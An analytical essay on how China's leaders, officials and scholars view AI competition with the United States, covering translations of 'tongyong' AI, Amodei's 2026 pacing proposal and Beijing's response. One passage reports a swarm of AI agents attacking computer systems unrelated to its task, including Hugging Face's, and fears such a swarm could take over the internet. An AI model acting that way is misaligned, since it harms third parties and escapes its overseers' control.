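An article's weight also depends on who signed it and what they stand to gain. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a commanding height in great-power competition. His article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, explained Xi's thinking to readers, and ChinaTalk notes that he once briefed Xi on AI. But Gao also runs Pengcheng Laboratory, a Huawei partner, which would benefit if Beijing agreed with him. An article in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, carries more weight, which is one reason its November 2026 essay on the dangers of frontier AI attracted attention.

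### What the Politburo meant by 通用人工智能

In late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), build an environment for innovation, and guard against risks. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, the term had apparently never before appeared in a statement attributed to Xi.

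The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, *tongyong*, mean "general" or "for general use". As in the 2017 AI plan, the phrase could mean AGI or just general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task without necessarily matching a human at most of them. If it meant AGI, China's leaders had endorsed one of the most ambitious goals in technology, but if it meant general-purpose AI, they had only taken note of systems like ChatGPT.

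Many people read the phrase as AGI. *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* (Jiang and Feng) translates it that way and takes the warning about risks to be about AGI. Chinese researchers also use the phrase to mean AGI. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) prints the English term beside the Chinese one.

Official translations also favour the term "AGI", but they are weaker evidence than they seem. In an English text, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) promises sustainable growth for the city's "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector". No company in Beijing was selling AI that matched humans at nearly everything, so the translators were apparently using "AGI" for the large models that local companies already made.

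State media explained the Politburo's phrase over the following months. ChinaTalk describes a People's Daily article that referred to the April meeting and contrasted *tongyong* AI, which could do many tasks, with specialised AI. The writer thought *tongyong* systems were still at an early stage. Nurmamat, in *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation*, reports a People's Daily commentary from June 2023 that listed office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as uses. This sounds like general-purpose AI. But Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, quotes a more ambitious definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which described a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

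Later in 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies and research institutes to take on projects in four "future industries". *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) lists these as *tongyong* AI, the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. For *tongyong* AI, MIIT asked for training chips, datasets, language and speech models, and applications in factories and hospitals, all by 2025. It set high standards, such as language models at the world's most advanced level, but did not ask for AI that could match people at most work.

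The application form shows what the ministry meant by *tongyong* AI more clearly than the targets do. In it, the ministry asked each applicant for its revenue from *tongyong* AI in the previous financial year. A company could have such revenue only if *tongyong* AI was already on sale, so the ministry cannot have meant AGI.

ChinaTalk's sceptical case also relies on the size of the computing clusters in this call, which it gives as just 1,024 chips. But 1,024 was the ministry's minimum. That is still only half the number DeepSeek used to train V3, though a minimum is weak evidence of how large a cluster the ministry hoped to see.

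"General-purpose AI" is therefore the better translation for 2023. The leaders may still have been interested in AGI, since a ministry can turn a grand aim into ordinary industrial projects, as Chinese officials often do with slogans. Heide also found that Beijing's city government wanted research into alternative paradigms for general AI, not only improvements to existing chatbots.

The translation also does not settle what the same characters mean elsewhere. In the 2026 Five-Year Plan, the government promised to "explore development paths" for *tongyong* AI, which Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates as artificial general intelligence. Companies had already been selling general-purpose models for years, so the government had less reason to explore how to develop those. AGI is therefore a more natural reading in 2026 than it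 was in 2023, although a commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* still called the phrase "genuinely ambiguous".

### What a costly signal is worth

When words are this ambiguous, choices that cost something can be more useful. Bayes' rule shows how much more. Take two hypotheses, that China is sprinting towards AGI and that it is not. The odds that it is not sprinting change as follows:

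new odds = old odds × P(evidence if not sprinting) / P(evidence if sprinting)

The numbers below are purely illustrative and start from even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if not sprinting | Probability if sprinting | New odds | Chance that China is not sprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory speech | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Costly refusal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The speech doesn't change the odds, however sincere it sounds, because a government sprinting toward AGI would be just as likely to give it. The refusal moves the odds to 60–40 because such a government would be less willing to accept the resulting delay. Beijing made this kind of refusal when it kept out most of the H200 chips its companies had ordered. The probability of 0.4 allows for a government that wants AGI but would accept a delay to build its own chips first.

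A second refusal, if it were independent and equally strong evidence, would raise the chance that China was not sprinting to 69%. But Beijing probably had similar motives for refusing the H20 and the H200, so counting the refusals as two independent signals would exaggerate the evidence. People who start with different estimates can also still disagree after seeing the same refusal. Someone who started at 20% should move to 27% after one refusal.

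Statements can be good evidence of intentions too, if officials will act on them, because an insincere statement could then lead to policies the speaker doesn't want. Xi's complaint about provinces all proposing AI projects was this kind of statement, but a speech to foreign diplomats would not be.

### One city and 61 articles

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) combines local government notices, newspaper reports, institute websites and map images to trace two projects in the same Wuhan development zone. In the first, from 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei set out to bring AI into the city's industries. In the second, an institute that Peking University established in 2022 began building a "large-scale social simulator", a model of city life populated by artificial agents. Its designers hope to use it to help govern the city,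 and expect AI to become more general by learning from such environments.

Hannas and colleagues conclude that this is a test for a nationwide programme to develop AGI. Their method can uncover work that national documents barely mention, and they print many of the original Chinese terms so that readers can check the translations. But most of their sources are organisations promoting their own work, or local newspapers repeating what those organisations said. They also translate *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI throughout, while other translators at CSET chose "general purpose AI" for an interview with Zhu Songchun, the scientist behind the simulator (English version of Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*).

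The inference from Wuhan to the whole country is weaker still. One institute describes its mission as "serving the whole country", a phrase many Chinese institutes might use. Hannas and colleagues also treat a funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. The passage they quote calls for realistic simulations based on physical principles but doesn't mention Wuhan or social control. It is evidence of support for this general kind of research, and the foundation may have had other projects in mind. Comparing Wuhan with several other cities would show whether it is a national pilot or one of many places competing for the central government's attention.

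Duff (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used almost the opposite method in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four Western essays on advanced AI, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Of these sources, 85% took no position on the essay they discussed, and only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays.

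Duff could see what was missing by comparing each Chinese version with the original. One financial news site translated nearly all of an essay by Amodei but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Duff thinks the editors were probably censoring themselves, because the originals were freely available in China and some sources did discuss the rivalry. They may also have expected readers to prefer news about technology.

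This is good evidence about what Chinese technology readers can find, and it suggests that many of them know the Western arguments about losing control of AI. It is much weaker evidence about the government, because almost none of the sources had state ties and page views do not show whether any officials were reading. Duff calls the coverage sympathetic, but an editor can summarise an essay without agreeing with it. He also infers that Beijing has no coherent, state-led account of transformative AI. That is plausible, but the government could have a view without telling technology bloggers to repeat it.

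### Mistakes on both sides

People who believe that China is racing often mistake its ambitions for capabilities. Some American misreadings of the 2017 AI plan made this mistake. ChinaTalk gives a more recent example from January 2025, when the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. That came to about $28 billion a year, and the money was also meant for robots, low-altitude aviation and new materials. The Wuhan centre that hosts the Institute of Automation's main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 400 quadrillion operations per second, in September 2024. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual, about 400 H800 chips could match it on paper, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about five times as many.

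People who doubt that China is racing can make the opposite mistake and treat silence as lack of interest. Suppose an uninterested government would say nothing about AGI 90% of the time, and one with a secret programme would say nothing 70% of the time. Silence then moves even odds only to about 56–44 in favour of lack of interest. Silence would be more informative if the large amounts of power, chips and construction that such a programme would need made it hard to hide.

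Foreign analysts may give too much weight to the Chinese experts they meet. In a comment on a ChinaTalk article, one participant in unofficial dialogues between the United States and China reported meeting more sceptics than believers in a Chinese race to AGI, but called this "hardly dispositive". That caution is sensible, since the people who attend such meetings are likely to be unusually interested in cooperation and practised at talking to foreigners. Some do have influence at home. China Media Project notes that two scientists who wrote about AI safety with Carnegie researchers also contributed to China's national standards.

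Both sides of this debate tend to write as if China had a single intention. One side treats what DeepSeek's founder says about AGI as evidence of Xi's aims, and the other treats what the State Council says about factories and hospitals as evidence of DeepSeek's. But when Washington eased its chip controls, Chinese companies and their government reacted in opposite ways, so a single prediction for China would have been wrong about one of them.

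## What Chinese leaders say about AI competition

At the Politburo's two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025, Xi Jinping explained why he wanted the technology. In 2018 he called AI a "strategic lever" in the global technology race and said it had a "lead goose effect". China Media Project cites both phrases to argue that China's leaders value AI above all for the international standing it brings. But Xi was comparing AI, not China, to the lead goose. He meant that progress in AI pulls other industries along, and in the same speech he described AI as a resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity.

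Xi's worry about foreign suppliers is older. In April 2016 he told a meeting on cybersecurity that reliance on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger, and compared it to building a house on someone else's foundations. In May 2018, six weeks after Washington cut ZTE off from American chips, he told the country's leading scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging. Chinese officials call these *qia bozi* ("stranglehold") technologies, usually translated as "chokepoints". Science and Technology Daily, a government newspaper, ran a series on 35 of them that year. The ZTE ban therefore amplified a worry Xi already had. American policy may have helped cause that worry too, since his 2016 speech came after Snowden's disclosures and the American ban on Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers.

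At the 2025 session, Xi told the Politburo to face up to China's shortcomings in AI and concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. The headline of the official summary began with self-reliance, whereas the 2018 headline was about leadership, planning and healthy development. But Xi had already told the 2018 session to keep core AI technologies in China's own hands, so the change was mainly in emphasis.

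### What foreign audiences hear

Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 about avoiding "unrestrained international competition." He also compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver needs working brakes before accelerating. Three months later, Xi told the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI.

Xi sounds more like Ding when he speaks to foreign audiences. In July 2026 he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai by asking how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. People's Daily quoted the passage again in November. He also said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

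These messages are compatible, because a government can want to lead in AI and also want rules for it. Chinese audiences also hear both messages. The summary of the 2025 Politburo session included warnings about AI's risks and a call for international cooperation, and Chinese newspapers report what Xi says to foreigners. But foreigners hear much less about winning the initiative than Chinese officials do.

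### Whether American race rhetoric changed the message

Chinese leaders usually complain about "some countries" without naming the United States. In March 2023, five months after the United States imposed the October 2022 export controls on chips, Xi told business representatives at an annual political meeting in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. The controls were probably only part of the reason he spoke so openly, since he was talking about the whole economy and China had also faced years of tariffs and blacklists.

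Xi's stated priorities for AI have been much steadier. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI, printed in Chinese by Caixin, that opened with an instruction from Xi to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing the technology. The English version, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), traces the instruction to April 2025, three months before the Trump administration published its plan "Winning the Race". Chen also quoted Xi's 2018 phrase about seizing the initiative in global technological competition. More than a year after the American plan came out, Chen was still explaining China's policy in words Xi had used before it. But Chinese officials repeat a leader's phrases long after circumstances change, so the wording could hide a real shift.

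China's plan for global AI governance looks more like a direct reply to the United States. The US government released its AI plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, without naming them.

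Beijing released its thirteen-point plan at a conference three days after the American plan, but it had scheduled the conference long before and could not have written the plan in three days. The message was not new. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, list two earlier Chinese proposals: a governance initiative in 2023 and a plan to help poorer countries build AI in 2024. Xi had used the first to object to technological monopolies and exclusive blocs, 21 months before the American plan.

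Wong and Fedasiuk think Beijing wants to set global standards because such standards help Chinese companies sell abroad. China Media Project found support for this in an official commentary on China's 2025 AI safety framework. The commentary said the framework would "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand globally. Beijing would have this commercial motive whatever Washington said. American talk of winning mainly made China's pitch to other countries more persuasive, because China could present itself as the country offering to share.

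Chinese spending also seems to have responded more to American export controls than to American rhetoric. Beijing raised its largest chip fund in 2024, after the controls but before the American plan "Winning the Race". Neither the AI Plus guidelines nor the unchanged target for research spending appears to be a response to that plan. In October 2025 the Party leadership did call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and other core technologies, but the controls gave it far more reason to do so than the plan's title did. American rhetoric seems to have changed the tone of what Chinese leaders say, while American restrictions made chips a higher priority and probably increased their funding.

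### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" that called for democracies to scale up fast. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that they slow down (Amodei 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

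Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

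Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" and to continue restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Under this plan, the United States would use part of its lead for safety work and protect the rest with export controls.

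Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei about the need to slow down, but Donald Trump did not. The next day he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

Asked about the essay on 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times had already dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. China's technology executives said little (Puel 2026, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*).

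### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen's essay appeared in the magazine of China's internet regulator the day after Amodei's, so he almost certainly wrote it before Amodei's was published. Chen, who runs China's main civilian intelligence and secret police agency, called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers. He wanted China to seize the opportunity first while guarding against six risks, in this order: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage, technological monopoly, disruption of social order, and changes in warfare.

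The first item on Chen's list is about hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which the Party would fear even if America had no lead. American export controls come under the fourth. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. His ranking may reflect his ministry's duties more than the leadership's priorities, since a security minister would naturally put subversion, hacking and spying ahead of chip supplies.

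Chen's comments on cyberattacks were a direct reaction to American progress. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, although Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. His remedies included closer monitoring and new laws, but also more research on chips and software. This resembles the reaction to AlphaGo, except that these models could be used as weapons. Mythos would be just as able to find weaknesses in Chinese networks if Washington used friendlier language.

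The essay also allows a direct comparison of what Chinese and foreign readers were told. The financial site JRJ published Chen's account of the six risks in Chinese, and the state newspaper China Daily summarised the essay for foreigners in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

| Subject | Chen's Chinese text | China Daily's English summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | "Some countries and organizations" |
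| Technology controls | Entity lists, monopolised standards and closed-source models | Restrictions on access to technology in the name of national security |
| Warfare | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Names no conflict |

The English summary is milder, perhaps because its editors wanted to avoid a quarrel eight days before Xi met Trump in Washington. Or they may only have been shortening a long essay, since they kept Chen's attack on "hegemonism and technological barriers". On the day the essay appeared, Caixin also reported that Xi had offered the BRICS group of emerging economies five initiatives, including one on open-source AI that everyone could use.

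### The September summit

Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September, their second summit of the year. That day Trump posted that "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi*, 2026). He evidently did not plan to ask Xi for a slowdown.

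The White House published the results late the following evening. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments would hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel to communicate about serious incidents. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to disclose. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes technology competition as one of the questions the leaders left unresolved.

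The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but three weeks later the Chinese commerce ministry's draft export controls still used the term "artificial intelligence". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but a reader who took it literally might conclude that Xi had agreed to talks about AI far more capable than humans.

In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again called for the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The US rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November. The Chinese government was therefore hearing Americans talk about shared limits while the US government was making it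 harder for Chinese laboratories to train models.

### Two readings of Beijing's refusal

Beijing had turned down a suggestion from the head of a company, which the American president had not endorsed. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the president called fears of extinction a "hoax" that same week. The refusal is therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would answer a formal offer from Washington. It is also consistent with two quite different accounts of Chinese policy.

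On the first account, China would race whatever anyone proposed. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has no interest in jeopardising it after years of catching up. But if China were determined to race, it would have had good reason to encourage Amodei. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged the frontier by seven months on average. If American companies halved their speed for a year and Chinese companies kept theirs, the Americans would make six months of progress and the Chinese twelve, which would cut the gap to one month. The real gain would be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from new American models. Even so, a China set on racing would have praised the American slowdown, objected only to the chip controls and carried on as before. Guo instead made it easy for American opponents of a slowdown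 to argue that China would never join one.

On the second account, Beijing distrusts a limit from people who are also trying to restrict it. Amodei had said openly that he wanted to preserve a large American lead, and some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown that Washington has imposed on China alone. A government with this objection would take the dangers seriously at home and cooperate where doing so did not lock in its disadvantage. Beijing did some of both. In the week after Guo's reply, it published a third edition of its AI safety framework, the first to cover recursive self-improvement, and Xi then agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

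A distrustful government that wanted to slow down would also have made a counter-offer, such as equal limits on both countries in return for an end to the chip controls. Beijing could have made one at the United Nations or through its own proposed organisation. Its 2025 governance plan contains no limit on the pace of frontier AI, and its leaders did not publicly propose one in the autumn of 2026. The dialogue and the incident channel required China to give up almost nothing, so a government that was racing could have accepted them too.

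Chinese officials may also think a slowdown is unnecessary. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. A government confident that it could do this could worry about AI escaping control and still see no need to build it more slowly.

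Distrust therefore explains the tone of China's refusal better than it explains why China has not proposed slowing down. If the United States had not been seeking a lead, Beijing would probably have answered Amodei more politely and might have agreed sooner to talks about safety, but it would not necessarily have slowed its companies. China's response to an American offer to relax chip controls in exchange for verified limits on training would be much better evidence of its motives than anything that happened in 2026. If China were determined to race, it would try to take the chips and keep the inspectors out, whereas if it mainly distrusted Washington, it would accept inspectors but want them in American laboratories too.

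## How Chinese international relations scholars see the rivalry

Chinese officials complain about American pressure but seldom explain in detail why they think the United States wants to stay ahead in AI. Chinese international relations scholars do offer detailed explanations, but they disagree. Some think Washington is defending its dominance, some think the two countries are frightening each other, and some blame American technology companies. They write mostly about American pressure rather than restraint, but each explanation implies an answer to whether China would hold back if the United States did.

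Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University sees the US-China rivalry as a contest for power. In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020), he argued that ideology drove the Cold War but competition over digital technology drives this rivalry, because the technology offers new ways to protect a country, enrich it and win it support abroad. If he is right, softer American language would change little, because both countries would still want the technology and neither would accept a limit that left it weaker than the other.

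### Why America wants a lead

The view that the United States is defending its hegemony is close to the official Chinese one. In *AI influencing ties between China and US*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Hou and Lan (2024) write that America uses AI for its own advantage and not for the common good. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that Washington is putting AI into conventional arms, and letting it spread to nuclear ones, to keep its military superiority. They want China to greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces while seeking international rules. A government that accepted this account would suspect a trick if America held back, and would probably keep developing AI until it no longer depended on American goodwill.

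Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), comes closest to the spiral critique. She writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to mistake even precautions for offensive moves. She also worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. On this account, China might return American restraint if it could see that the restraint was real. But Xiao wants the two countries to cooperate on risks while still competing over capabilities, so even she does not say that China would slow down.

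Her former colleague Zhu Rongsheng described a similar fear of falling behind among several countries' armed forces. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, Zhu (2021) cited figures showing that the Pentagon's AI spending rose from about $600 million in 2016 to $927 million in 2020.

Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks mutual fear only partly explains the rivalry. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour, not merely to preserve the status quo. He expects neither to make concessions on its own initiative. In Richardson's terms, Qi sees China as driven partly by its own ambition and partly by reaction to America, so unilateral American restraint would reduce only the reaction.

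Di Dongsheng of Renmin University puts more weight on American domestic politics. *China's AI Strategy* (Di, 2025), an essay translated by the newsletter Sinification, claims that a "tech right" around the investor Peter Thiel has overpowered Wall Street and now supplies Donald Trump with money and senior officials. Some American journalists make a related complaint. Transformer reports that Silicon Valley's biggest companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements and industry papers. If lobbying is the main cause of American hostility, that hostility could fade once the companies lose influence, but it could also return after the next election.

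Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives reasons to doubt that lobbying explains so much. In the Guancha.cn interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she points out that the companies want different things. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks banning Chinese models would not help America compete. Yet the companies and both political parties all believe that China is America's main rival in AI. She says Americans disagree only about how to compete. If she is right, one lobby's defeat would change the methods of American policy more than its aim.

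Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, reports in China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry* that some Chinese scholars read Trump's National Security Strategy in a similar way. They think Washington is narrowing the competition to economics, technology and a few flashpoints, and that a friendlier American government might still compete hard over AI.

| Why America wants a lead | How its restraint might look from Beijing | Likely Chinese response |
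|---|---|---|
| To preserve its hegemony | A tactic, or a sign of weakness | Take the benefits and keep building |
| Both countries are afraid | Evidence that the threat has eased | Some restraint, if Beijing can verify America's |
| Both countries want an advantage | An opportunity as well as a relief | Restraint only as part of a deal |
| Technology companies lobby for it | A policy that may not last | Wait, or ask for guarantees |

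### Lu and Cai on Trump's second term

Scholars often combine these explanations. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), of Tongji University in Shanghai, cite American hegemony, mutual fear and lobbying in their journal article *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*.

Lu and Cai begin with a change in American policy. Joe Biden tried to combine a technological lead with safety rules, while Donald Trump repealed Biden's main executive order on AI and put competition first. They concede that Trump's officials kept some risk-management requirements for government agencies.

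They attribute the change to three things. Companies had invested enormous sums in AI without knowing whether the investment would pay off, which made the government reluctant to regulate them. A "tech right" that included David Sacks gained unusual influence in the White House and argued that safety rules would give America's rivals an advantage. Chinese companies were also catching up, using open models that needed less computing power.

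Their main claim is that once Chinese models came close to American ones, Washington went from trying to stay ahead to trying to make its lead permanent. As evidence they cite tighter chip controls, visa restrictions and the growth of the Entity List, which by late September 2025 contained 3,163 organisations from China and elsewhere. They say China responded by building its own AI ecosystem, releasing open-weight models and looking for partners abroad. They note that the Politburo held its April 2025 study session on AI while Americans were discussing whether to put DeepSeek on the Entity List. But Xi Jinping had already called for self-reliance in AI in 2018, so the timing is weak evidence that American pressure prompted China's response.

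Lu and Cai argue that because military AI is secret and hard to assess, each government assumes the worst about the other and treats defensive systems as offensive ones. They recommend a hotline, agreed limits on deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-enabled attacks, and continued contact between universities and companies when governments cannot cooperate. They also want China to keep strengthening its own technology. Although they call for "structural restraint", they do not propose that either country develop AI more slowly.

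Lu and Cai's treatment of Nvidia's H20 chip shows how Chinese international relations scholars might interpret a partial American retreat. Washington really did ease its controls when it allowed sales again in July 2025, but this did not reassure them. They saw the decision as a way for the United States to take customers from Huawei, track the chips and collect 15% of the revenue. They had good reason to be suspicious, because Howard Lutnick hoped Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology.

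Some of their evidence is wrong. They say Trump tightened "Buy American" rules in February 2024, when Biden was president. They also describe a 2025 Pentagon plan that made generative language models central to rapid military decisions, but the announcement they cite dates from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Americans exaggerated China's 2017 AI plan in much the same way, and such mistakes by either side can contribute to escalation.

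### Scholars who want China to win

Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen) calls the rivalry a "knockout game" (Zhou 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, South China Morning Post). He fears that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security, and that the loss of power could even affect its leverage over Taiwan. If the rivalry is a knockout game, China would have no reason to return American restraint, because a US slowdown would give it a chance to eliminate its rival.

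Huang's advice, however, is mostly about Chinese institutions. He wants leading companies to take over basic research and talent training from state universities, where he thinks bureaucratic targets stifle creativity. The newspaper had already reported Xi's call to overhaul the innovation system. Huang may sincerely fear defeat, but the threat also helps him argue for reforms he would want anyway.

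Di thinks Americans are chasing a "singularity" that may never arrive, and he expects their AI bubble to burst. He wants China to win the global market instead, by using subsidies and diplomacy to spread cheap Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". He thinks data and revenue from the six billion people outside China and the United States may decide the contest. An American pause in work on AGI would hardly affect this plan. If American companies also stopped selling abroad, Chinese ones would take their customers.

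Di and Cai Cuihong disagree about whether American pressure has helped China. Di says badly designed sanctions spurred China to create a domestic chip supply chain, and that a shortage of computing power pushed its engineers towards better algorithms. He also credits an innate Chinese talent for mathematics, citing photographs of Olympiad winners and AI research teams as evidence. Cai Cuihong is more cautious, expecting pressure to raise costs first and encourage substitutes later, with a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. She thinks American pressure could make the gap permanent if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's inferior products.

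### Scholars who reject the race

In a 2026 talk at the Shanghai Forum, Xiao called the race framing "strategically counterproductive" because no country controls all the supply chains, research and talent that AI depends on. She blames Washington more than Beijing. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she and her colleagues write that the language of winning dominates many American policy discussions, and they ask Washington to change its mindset.

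Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn of a "trap" in comparing AI to nuclear weapons. They argue that the comparison hides how differently the two technologies work, and that thinking in terms of a new Cold War leaves out every country except the United States and China. Chinese officials could fall into this trap as easily as American ones. Su and Jia do not deny that the two countries are competing, since they want policymakers to judge that competition accurately.

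Qi (2025) also doubts that one word can describe the whole relationship. *超越二元论* sorts countries' dealings over AI into four types (regulation, joint development, racing and cautious separation) by how dangerous an application is and how easily people can recognise the danger. Two countries can race to build language models and still work together on green industry.

Cai Cuihong makes the related argument in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* that linked supply chains, common dangers and international communities of engineers create a "symbiotic competition" that makes outright confrontation less likely. If she is right, cutting those links through export controls would remove some of the restraint on both countries.

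These scholars give Americans the most reason to hope that China would respond to restraint, but their proposals are modest, and none would require China to train its models more slowly. Sun wants China and the United States to persuade other nuclear powers to promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Xiao suggests technical exchanges and emergency contact points.

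### A review of 140 articles on military AI

A few prominent scholars may not be typical of Chinese thinking. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng (2025) took a wider sample, collecting every article in the academic database CNKI with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. He reviewed all 140 articles, which date from 1988 to 2022 and total more than 800,000 Chinese characters, and used software to count words.

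Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. Zeng found both anxiety and admiration, and much more interest in catching up with America than in overtaking it. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University wrote of AI in warfare that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Someone who believes this would be slow to trust an American pause, because China could fall behind permanently if that trust were misplaced.

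The sample may overstate support for military AI, because people who write about the subject tend to favour it. Its authors were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng found few sceptics, among them Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles also stop in 2022, too early to show much about reactions to ChatGPT or that October's chip controls. In a separate article, *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) argues that ChatGPT made Chinese leaders fear falling behind but also fear for the Party's control, which led them to regulate generative AI.

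Zeng thinks Chinese admiration for the United States could be useful, because strategists who copy American ideas, policies and technology might copy American safety rules too. China could then adopt restraint without first having to trust the United States. China's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, two years after the United States made the same commitment, fits this idea. But most of the copying that Zeng documents strengthens China's armed forces, and strategists may be less eager to copy rules that constrain those forces.

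### How much influence the scholars have

Official think tanks have the most direct links to ministries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is attached to the Ministry of State Security, and the China Institute of International Studies is attached to the foreign ministry. University scholars have looser connections. According to Sinification, Di has frequent exchanges with officials from the planning, industry and foreign ministries. The founding chair of CISS is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as China-US Focus notes, and the centre has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

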